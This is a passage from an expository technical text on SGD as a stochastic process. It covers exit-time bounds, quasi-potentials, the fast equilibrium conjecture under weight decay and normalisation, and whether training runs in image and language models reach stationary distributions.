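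The bound remains useful until the ball has shrunk to roughly the size of the random fluctuations, and the time this takes grows only logarithmically with B/η. The double-well example has R₀ = 0.1 around the left minimum, where λ = 0.92, with isotropic noise of variance 32 and η = 0.1. With a batch of 32,000, the bound is informative for 33 steps. With a batch of 32, the subtracted term exceeds 1 before the end of the first step, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the runs do gather in the left well.

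### Two bounds on the time to leave

For the later phase, Barbieri and colleagues bound the mean exit time, the average time until a run first leaves a region. The lower bound follows from the squared distance to the minimum. Noise raises its mean by at most ησd/B per unit of time, and near a minimum the slope only lowers it. A run that starts at distance r therefore needs, on average, at least

B(R² − r²)/(ησd)

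units of training time to leave a ball of radius R.

Without noise a run may never leave, so the upper bound needs some. It is enough that one fixed direction has noise variance at least β throughout the region. Let M be the steepest slope in the region, and let the region fit inside a ball of radius R. The mean exit time is then at most

(1/M) · ( exp(4MB(R + 1)²/(βη)) − 1 ).

The theorem holds for every η, whereas large-deviation estimates hold only in the limit of small η. It also holds even if all other directions have no noise.

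The two bounds are far apart. The table applies them to the interval from −2 to 0 in the double well, for runs that start at −1, again with isotropic noise of variance 32 and η = 0.1. The lower-bound theorem assumes a convex loss, and the double well is not convex on all of this interval, but the proof only requires that the slope push runs back towards the minimum.

| Batch size | Lower bound (steps) | Actual mean (steps) | Upper bound (steps) |
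|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100 | 3,600 | 10⁴¹⁷ |
| 64 | 200 | 510,000 | 10⁸³⁴ |
| 128 | 400 | 11 billion | 10¹⁶⁶⁸ |

The lower bound is proportional to B/η because it leaves out the slope that SGD has to climb. The actual escape time and the upper bound are exponential in B/η. The exponent in the upper bound is far too large because it depends on the steepest slope and the size of the region instead of the barrier height.

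The condition on the noise also excludes any region that contains a perfect fit, because all noise vanishes at a perfect fit. Runs can then converge to the perfect fits and never leave, as in Wojtowytsch's model.

### The quasi-potential

Large-deviation theory gives the correct exponent without a formula for the stationary density. It asks which unlikely sequence of noise could carry a run along a given path. To follow a path φ(t), the noise must supply the velocity φ′ + ∇L(φ) at each moment. Over a short time dt, the noise is Gaussian with covariance (η/B)Σ dt, so if Σ is invertible the probability of staying close to the path is roughly exp(−(B/η)·A), where

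A = ½ ∫ (φ′ + ∇L)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ′ + ∇L) dt

is called the action. The quasi-potential V(x,y) is the smallest action of any path from x to y, whatever its duration. Moving downhill along the slope costs nothing. The mean time to leave a basin grows like exp(V·B/η), where V is the cost of the cheapest way out.

With isotropic noise, expanding the square gives

A = (1/2β) ∫ |φ′ − ∇L|² dt + (2/β)·(L(end) − L(start)).

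The first term vanishes if the path climbs along the gradient, so V = 2H/β for a barrier of height H. Since T = ηβ/(2B), the exponent is H/T, as in the Eyring-Kramers formula.

With anisotropic noise, the most likely escape route need not cross the lowest pass. Suppose one pass has height 0.1 and lies in a direction with noise variance 1, while a second has height 0.2 and lies in a perpendicular direction with variance 4. If the two directions do not interact, the quasipotential barriers (twice the height divided by the variance) are 0.2 and 0.1, so at small η/B almost all runs leave over the higher pass.

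With one parameter, the quasi-potential for a climb is V = 2∫(L′/Σ)dw. Multiplying V by B/η gives the integral in the exponent of the earlier one-parameter density, but the quasi-potential omits that density's factor 1/D. For the double well with weaker noise on the right, it predicts an imbalance of about 150 to 1, close to the exact ratio of about 200 to 1.

### Discrete SGD and the time to reach the best minimum

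The action above describes the diffusion. For SGD itself, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, replace the squared term by a function that depends on the full distribution of the batch gradient g:

ℓ(w,v) = maximum over q of ( q·v − log E exp(−q·g(w)) ).

This measures how unlikely it is to move with velocity v. For Gaussian noise it equals the expression above, including the factor B. For other noise it differs, and the difference affects the exponent even as η goes to zero.

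If the gradient noise in the double well is +1 or −1 with equal probability and B = 1, the effective barrier to escape is 0.538, compared with 0.5 for Gaussian noise of the same variance. The predicted crossing times differ by a factor of about 2 at η = 0.05 and about 20 at η = 0.0125. The diffusion approximation therefore predicts crossing times less accurately as the learning rate falls, which is what Heskes saw in simulations.

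An earlier paper by the same group, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, applies this theory to the stationary state. In the long run, SGD concentrates near the local minima according to an approximate Gibbs distribution with temperature η. This distribution uses an energy computed from the transition costs in place of the loss, so the minimum that SGD favours may not have the lowest loss.

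The 2025 paper estimates how many steps SGD needs to reach the global minimum. For any ε > 0, the mean number of steps lies between exp((E − ε)/η) and exp((E + ε)/η) when η is small enough. E comes from a graph whose nodes are the minima and other critical points and whose edges carry the transition costs. It is zero for every starting point if and only if all local minima are global.

Azizian and colleagues illustrate the result with a two-parameter loss that has three minima in a row, with the global minimum at one end. Runs start near the middle minimum. Some first fall into the far minimum, which is deeper than the middle one, and these runs determine the mean time to reach the global minimum. With isotropic Gaussian noise, the exponent of that time is the height from the far minimum to the pass next to the global minimum, divided by T. In 500 runs at each of several learning rates, a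 line with the predicted slope explained 97 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time, and a line with a fitted slope explained 99 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the loss and its slope grow without limit, that the slope changes at a bounded rate, and that the critical points form finitely many connected sets. The noise must have light tails, and every transition must have a finite cost. The earlier double well with slope noise of ±0.38 violates the last condition, since no sequence of steps leads over the barrier. The lower bound also requires that the global minimum attract nearby runs strongly enough.

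The most restrictive assumption for neural networks is that the noise covariance is positive definite everywhere. Azizian and colleagues say that minibatch training with weight decay meets their noise assumptions, but a model with at least as many parameters as training examples never meets them, because some directions receive no noise. Azizian and colleagues also suggest that networks without poor local minima reach the global minimum in less than exponential time. However, the known results showing that networks have no poor local minima typically concern networks with more parameters than examples, to which the theorem does not apply.

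## Do training runs reach a stationary distribution?

One hundred epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images take about 39,000 steps. At η = 0.1, an error shrinks by a factor of e in 10 steps along a direction with curvature 1, and in 100,000 steps along one with curvature 0.0001. In the double-well example, crossing a barrier ten times as high as the temperature takes about a million steps. A run of this length can therefore settle in the steep directions of one basin but not in the flattest, and it will rarely cross high barriers.

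Whether the parameters need to reach a stationary distribution depends on which quantity has to settle. If the distribution of the parameters is stationary, so are the distributions of the function that the network computes and of the loss. The reverse does not hold, because networks with the same loss can misclassify different images, and networks with different parameters can compute the same function, for example if two hidden units are swapped. In the double well, the mean loss settles long before the runs have spread over both minima.

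### The fast equilibrium conjecture

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, proposed that the function settles quickly in networks with normalisation layers. Such layers, of which batch normalisation is one, make the output independent of the overall size of the weights before them. With weight decay of strength λ_wd, each step is

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ_wd)wₖ − ηgₖ(wₖ).

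Suppose two groups of runs start from different distributions and use the same η and λ_wd. According to the conjecture, after on the order of 1/(ηλ_wd) steps, the two groups' outputs on any given input have almost the same distribution. A stronger version adds that these distributions stay close if both groups then switch to the same new schedule. The conjecture excludes pathological starts, such as a network whose units are all inactive, but gives no general criterion for identifying them.

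The time scale comes from the size of the weights. In a normalised network, L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. The gradient is then perpendicular to w, and its length is proportional to 1/|w|. Let N = |w|², and let G² be the mean squared length of the batch gradient at |w| = 1, which we treat as constant. By Pythagoras's theorem, one step changes N by about

−2ηλ_wd N + η²G²/N.

Weight decay shortens the weight vector, while gradient steps lengthen it, especially when it is short. Multiplying by 2N gives the change in N²:

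−4ηλ_wd N² + 2η²G².

N² therefore approaches ηG²/(2λ_wd), and the remaining difference shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(4ηλ_wd) steps. At the limit, each step turns the weight vector by an angle of

ηG/N = √(2ηλ_wd) radians.

If successive turns are in unrelated directions, the squares of their angles add up, so the vector turns by about one radian in 1/(2ηλ_wd) steps. Weight decay also shrinks the contribution of the starting weights to a fraction exp(−ηλ_wd k) of its original size after k steps. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it, because later gradients depend on the weights that earlier gradients produced.

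In *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, Li, Wang and Yu (2022) trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.8 and λ_wd = 0.0005. With these values, 1/(ηλ_wd) is 2,500 steps, or 6.4 epochs with batches of 128. Each step turns the weights by 1.6 degrees. η/N acts as the learning rate for the direction of the weights, and its limit is proportional to √(ηλ_wd). The time to cross a barrier is therefore of order exp(c/√(ηλ_wd)) = exp(50c), where c depends on the barrier, the noise and the batch size. With c = 1, this is about 5 × 10²¹ steps.

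### Tests of the conjecture

In the most direct test, Li, Lyu and Arora trained a four-layer network on MNIST 500 times under each of three schedules. The first kept the learning rate η and the weight decay λ_wd at 0.1. The second started with four times the learning rate and the third with four times the weight decay, and each halved the larger value every 40 epochs. From epoch 81, all three schedules had the same product ηλ_wd, and their training and test errors were almost the same. The errors still agreed after all runs switched to η = 0.01 without weight decay. The estimated difference between the groups' predictions, averaged over the test images, fell as the number of runs increased. This is expected if the distributions are equal, because small samples differ even when they come from the same distribution.

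On CIFAR-10, five runs with random schedules for the first 500 epochs reached similar accuracies and weight norms once their settings matched. In another experiment, Li, Lyu and Arora divided η by 10 and multiplied λ_wd by 10, which keeps the product the same but disturbs the balance between the two effects on the norm. The number of steps needed to recover was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ_wd). These experiments support the 1/(ηλ_wd) time scale, but similar accuracies do not prove that the output distributions are the same.

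The 2022 CIFAR-10 run shows a slower change. Its accuracy and weight norm levelled off within 100 epochs. Li, Wang and Yu then took networks from various epochs, lowered η to 0.001 and trained them for 1,000 more epochs. Networks taken well after epoch 100 ended with significantly higher test accuracy than the one from epoch 100. If the batches held 128 images, 100 epochs is 16 times 1/(ηλ_wd). The strong version of the conjecture can still be correct, but only if the constant in front of 1/(ηλ_wd) is large.

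### The proofs and their assumptions

Li, Wang and Yu proved part of the conjecture for small ηλ_wd, assuming that the minima form a connected surface instead of isolated points. SGD first descends to this surface and then moves slowly along it. After weights and time are rescaled, the slow movement approaches a diffusion with a single stationary distribution. Once the norm has settled, one unit of rescaled time is 1/(2ηλ_wd) steps, or 1,250 in the CIFAR-10 case. The number of units the diffusion takes to reach its stationary distribution depends on the network, and the theorem does not specify it.

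Without weight decay, the same diffusion appears, but the weights keep growing and their direction changes more and more slowly. By the paper's formula, progress that takes 10,000 steps at ηλ_wd = 0.0004 would take about 5.6 billion steps without weight decay.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth, that it curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to the surface, and that the surface is analytic (locally given by convergent power series). It requires runs to start where gradient descent leads to the surface, and η to be at most a fixed multiple of λ_wd. In the CIFAR-10 run, η is 1,600 times λ_wd.

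The hardest assumption to reconcile with real networks is that noise acts in every direction along the surface, apart from changes in the overall size of the weights. But if the surface exists because of a continuous symmetry, such as doubling one weight and halving another, moving along it changes no example's loss. Every example's gradient is therefore zero in that direction, and so is the noise. Noise proportional to the Hessian is also zero along the surface, because the Hessian is zero in those directions. When a network fits all examples perfectly under squared error, there is no noise in any direction.

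*Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) drops the assumptions that the surface is connected and analytic but keeps the one about noise. It proves that, for most starting points, a run very probably stays in its first basin for an exponentially long time and reaches an equilibrium there. Different basins can have different equilibria, which weakens the original claim that the equilibrium does not depend on the starting point. The outputs agree if the basins are copies of each other, as when hidden units are swapped, but otherwise they may differ.

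Their experiments on small networks suggest the same conclusion. They trained a network with 1,786 parameters on 1,280 MNIST images, with 15 runs from each of two starting points. After 800,000 steps, or about 780 times 1/(ηλ_wd), the spread within each group and the distance between the groups had both levelled off, but the distance was much larger than the spread. A network with 2,658 parameters behaved similarly on CIFAR-10 images over 1.28 million steps.

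### Weights that keep travelling

In larger networks, the weights can keep moving away from earlier positions after the loss has levelled off. Kunin and colleagues resumed training two ResNets and three VGG networks on ImageNet for ten epochs, about 50,000 steps, with batch size 256 and momentum 0.9. The step length stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting point after k steps grew like kᶜ. Ordinary Brownian motion has c = 1, and diffusion with any other exponent is called anomalous.

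For ResNet-18, the exponent rose as Kunin and colleagues fitted longer stretches of training. In separate two-epoch runs, it depended on learning rate, batch size and momentum, falling as the learning rate increased. They explain this by correlations between steps, since movement in the same direction adds up while oscillations partly cancel. Even without momentum, a mixture of curvatures can produce a power law. If the noise is proportional to the curvature λ and the density of directions falls like λ^(−3/2), the squared distance grows like √k until the flattest directions settle.

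These runs are too short to test the fast equilibrium conjecture. The ResNets used η = 0.0001 and λ_wd = 0.0001. Allowing for momentum, the time scale 1/(ηλ_wd) is about 10 million steps, so the experiment covered only 0.5 per cent of it. For the VGG networks, it covered 0.25 per cent. Li, Lyu and Arora followed a network on CIFAR-10 for much longer. Between epochs 2,000 and 8,000, the distance between its weights at two times kept growing as the gap between those times increased, and became comparable to the length of the weight vector. In a stationary Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, this distance would level off.

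*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* explains such movement separately for each direction. As in the earlier quadratic example, if many runs start from the same point near a minimum, their variance along a direction with curvature λᵢ first grows in proportion to the number of steps (an exponent of 1), then levels off after about 1/(2ηλᵢ) steps. Ignashin and colleagues tested this on three networks.

| Network and data | Parameters | Largest curvature | Sharp directions | Nearly flat directions |
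|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 386 | 6 | Settled | Kept spreading |
| Small transformer, Shakespeare | 960 | 217 | Settled | Kept spreading |
| Larger transformer, WikiText-2 | 6.6 million | 56 | Settled | Not measured |

The experiment on the largest model used 50 runs of 500 to 1,000 steps, all starting from the same trained network. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, the variance in the 20 sharpest directions approached its limit with a time constant of 9 to 11 steps. For a direction with curvature 0.01, the time constant would be about 50,000 steps. The network was also far from fully trained. Its validation loss was 6.63, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.13 per cent for the correct next token.

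In the local model of Ignashin and colleagues, a direction with zero or negative curvature has no stationary distribution. They conclude the same about nearly flat directions, but a small positive curvature only delays settling. Weight decay adds λ_wd to every curvature, so even a completely flat direction settles in about 1/(2ηλ_wd) steps. This is again the time scale of the conjecture, although this case doesn't involve normalisation.

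The loss can settle before the parameters do because flat directions barely affect it. Suppose 100 directions have curvature 1 and a million have curvature 0.000001, with noise proportional to curvature. If runs start at the minimum with η = 0.1, the mean loss reaches 99 per cent of its final value within 39,000 steps. By then, the total variance of the parameters is below 1 per cent of its final value.

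### Freezing before equilibrium

Training runs may stop moving between basins before the share of runs in each basin reaches equilibrium. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on MNIST in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They saved a network at different times during SGD and continued from each saved point with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each continuation should descend into the basin that SGD occupied at that time. They compared which test images the resulting networks misclassified. The freezing time is the earliest point after which all continuations make similar errors.

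In 20 runs with η = 0.05 and B = 50, continuations from later points ended in flatter regions, but this trend weakened after freezing. When Yang and colleagues varied η from 0.002 to 0.1 and B from 10 to 500, freezing happened later in training at larger η/B. In most settings, it happened by the time training accuracy reached 100%.

They explain freezing with a model of two equally deep valleys that become flatter as training proceeds, while the barrier between them grows. The noise is proportional to the Hessian, so it weakens as the valleys flatten, and crossings eventually stop. Training for ten times as long postpones freezing only a little. In the earlier double well, a run at η = 0.1 with 100,000 steps left typically stops crossing when the barrier reaches 7.7 times the temperature, and a run with a million steps left stops at 10 times the temperature.

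At any given stage of the model, a run is more likely to be in the flatter valley because the noise there is weaker. Stronger overall noise reduces this bias, but it also delays freezing, the point at which runs stop moving between valleys, to a stage where the bias is greater. In simulations, the delay had the larger effect, so stronger noise led more runs to end in the flat valley. The minimum where a run ends up therefore depends on the landscape and the noise at the time of freezing, not only on the final learning rate and batch size.

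The MNIST results fit this account but do not prove that runs crossed barriers. Early continuations may differ only because the network was still moving downhill in directions that separate one solution from another. Yang and colleagues found barriers between the endpoints of independent runs, but only along the interpolation paths they examined. Other paths might avoid these barriers.

### Language models and learning rate decay

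Language-model pretraining usually makes one pass over the data and often ends while the loss is still falling, so the parameters as a whole are not stationary. Part of the system can still follow an equilibrium that changes with the learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes the weights under AdamW as a moving average of past updates over roughly 1/(ηλ_wd) steps. With a typical weight decay of λ_wd = 0.1 and a learning rate of η = 0.0003, this is about 33,000 steps. *Power Lines* (2025) expresses the same time scale as a fraction of the run and proposes that the best fraction falls as a power law with the number of tokens per parameter.

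*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) compares two AdamW runs in which the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ_wd was 0.0004. One run had twice the learning rate and half the weight decay of the other. Their training losses were nearly identical, but certain attention weights were about twice as large in the run with the higher learning rate. AdamW's updates have a length roughly proportional to η, whatever the size of the gradient. The norm of the weights should therefore settle where growth from the updates balances shrinkage from weight decay, at a value proportional to √(η/λ_wd), which is twice as large for the run with the higher learning rate.

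By the same calculation, very small initial weights come within a factor of √2 of their final norm after 0.35/(ηλ_wd) steps, or about 870 steps here. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that a similar model does not accurately predict the norm during real training, because gradients change rapidly at the start. The model's equilibrium predictions remain informative.

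Learning rate decay moves the equilibrium and makes it harder to reach. In a 1.2-billion-parameter run in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, the norms of attention weights rose during warm-up and fell as the learning rate decreased. But the timescale of weight decay, 1/(ηλ_wd) steps, grows without limit as η approaches zero. If η falls linearly to zero over 10,000 steps from ηλ_wd = 0.0004, weight decay removes 86 per cent of the contribution of the weights present when the decay began. Over the last 1,000 steps, it removes only 2 per cent of the contribution of the weights present at the start of those steps. The final weights therefore lag behind the equilibrium as it moves. *Straight to Zero* nevertheless finds that linear decay to zero works best for language models.

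Li, Lyu and Arora had already suggested stopping training before it reaches a new equilibrium. When η is cut by a factor of 10 in a normalised network trained with SGD, η/N at first falls by the same factor. The weights then shrink until η/N is only √10 (about 3.2) times lower than before the cut, and the noise partly returns. In the CIFAR-10 case, after a cut from η = 0.8 to 0.08, η/N takes about 22,800 steps to come within 10 per cent of its new limit. Stopping earlier preserves the benefit of the lower noise.

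Two further studies give indirect evidence. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), tenfold cuts in the learning rate of GPT-2 Small restricted how much the singular values of its weights could vary, but smaller steps would have this effect even far from equilibrium. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) finds that, for a given shape of schedule, how well a finished model handles data from different stages of its training depends mainly on 1/(ηλ_wd). This supports a limited memory for past data, but testing the conjecture would require comparing the outputs of many runs from different starts.

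### What remains useful if only part of the system settles

Comparing training settings often doesn't require runs to reach a stationary distribution. Runs with the same ratio η/B can behave alike throughout training because they follow approximately the same stochastic equation.

Local stationary theory can still predict fluctuations in sharp directions and the part of the loss they cause, but only if the sharp directions settle faster than slow movement in other directions changes their curvature and noise. A distribution can also look stationary for a while and then change. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that their deep linear networks with label noise eventually collapse to a single point, although the runs resemble a Boltzmann distribution at the end of training.

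If the distribution of the outputs has settled, we can use a long run to estimate their average and spread even while the weights keep moving. The estimate covers only the basins the run visits, so we still need runs from independent starts if other basins contain different functions.

Sampling parameters from a chosen distribution, as Mandt and colleagues proposed, is more demanding. In the example with a million nearly flat directions, the standard deviation along each is only 9 per cent of its final value after 39,000 steps. A sampler would greatly understate the uncertainty along these directions, which matters if predictions on new inputs depend on them even though the training loss hardly does.

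The Gibbs shares of different basins are the least reliable prediction, because they require runs to keep crossing between basins until the end of training. If crossings stop earlier, the shares stay fixed from then on, at values that depend on the starting distribution, the changing landscape and the schedule up to that point.
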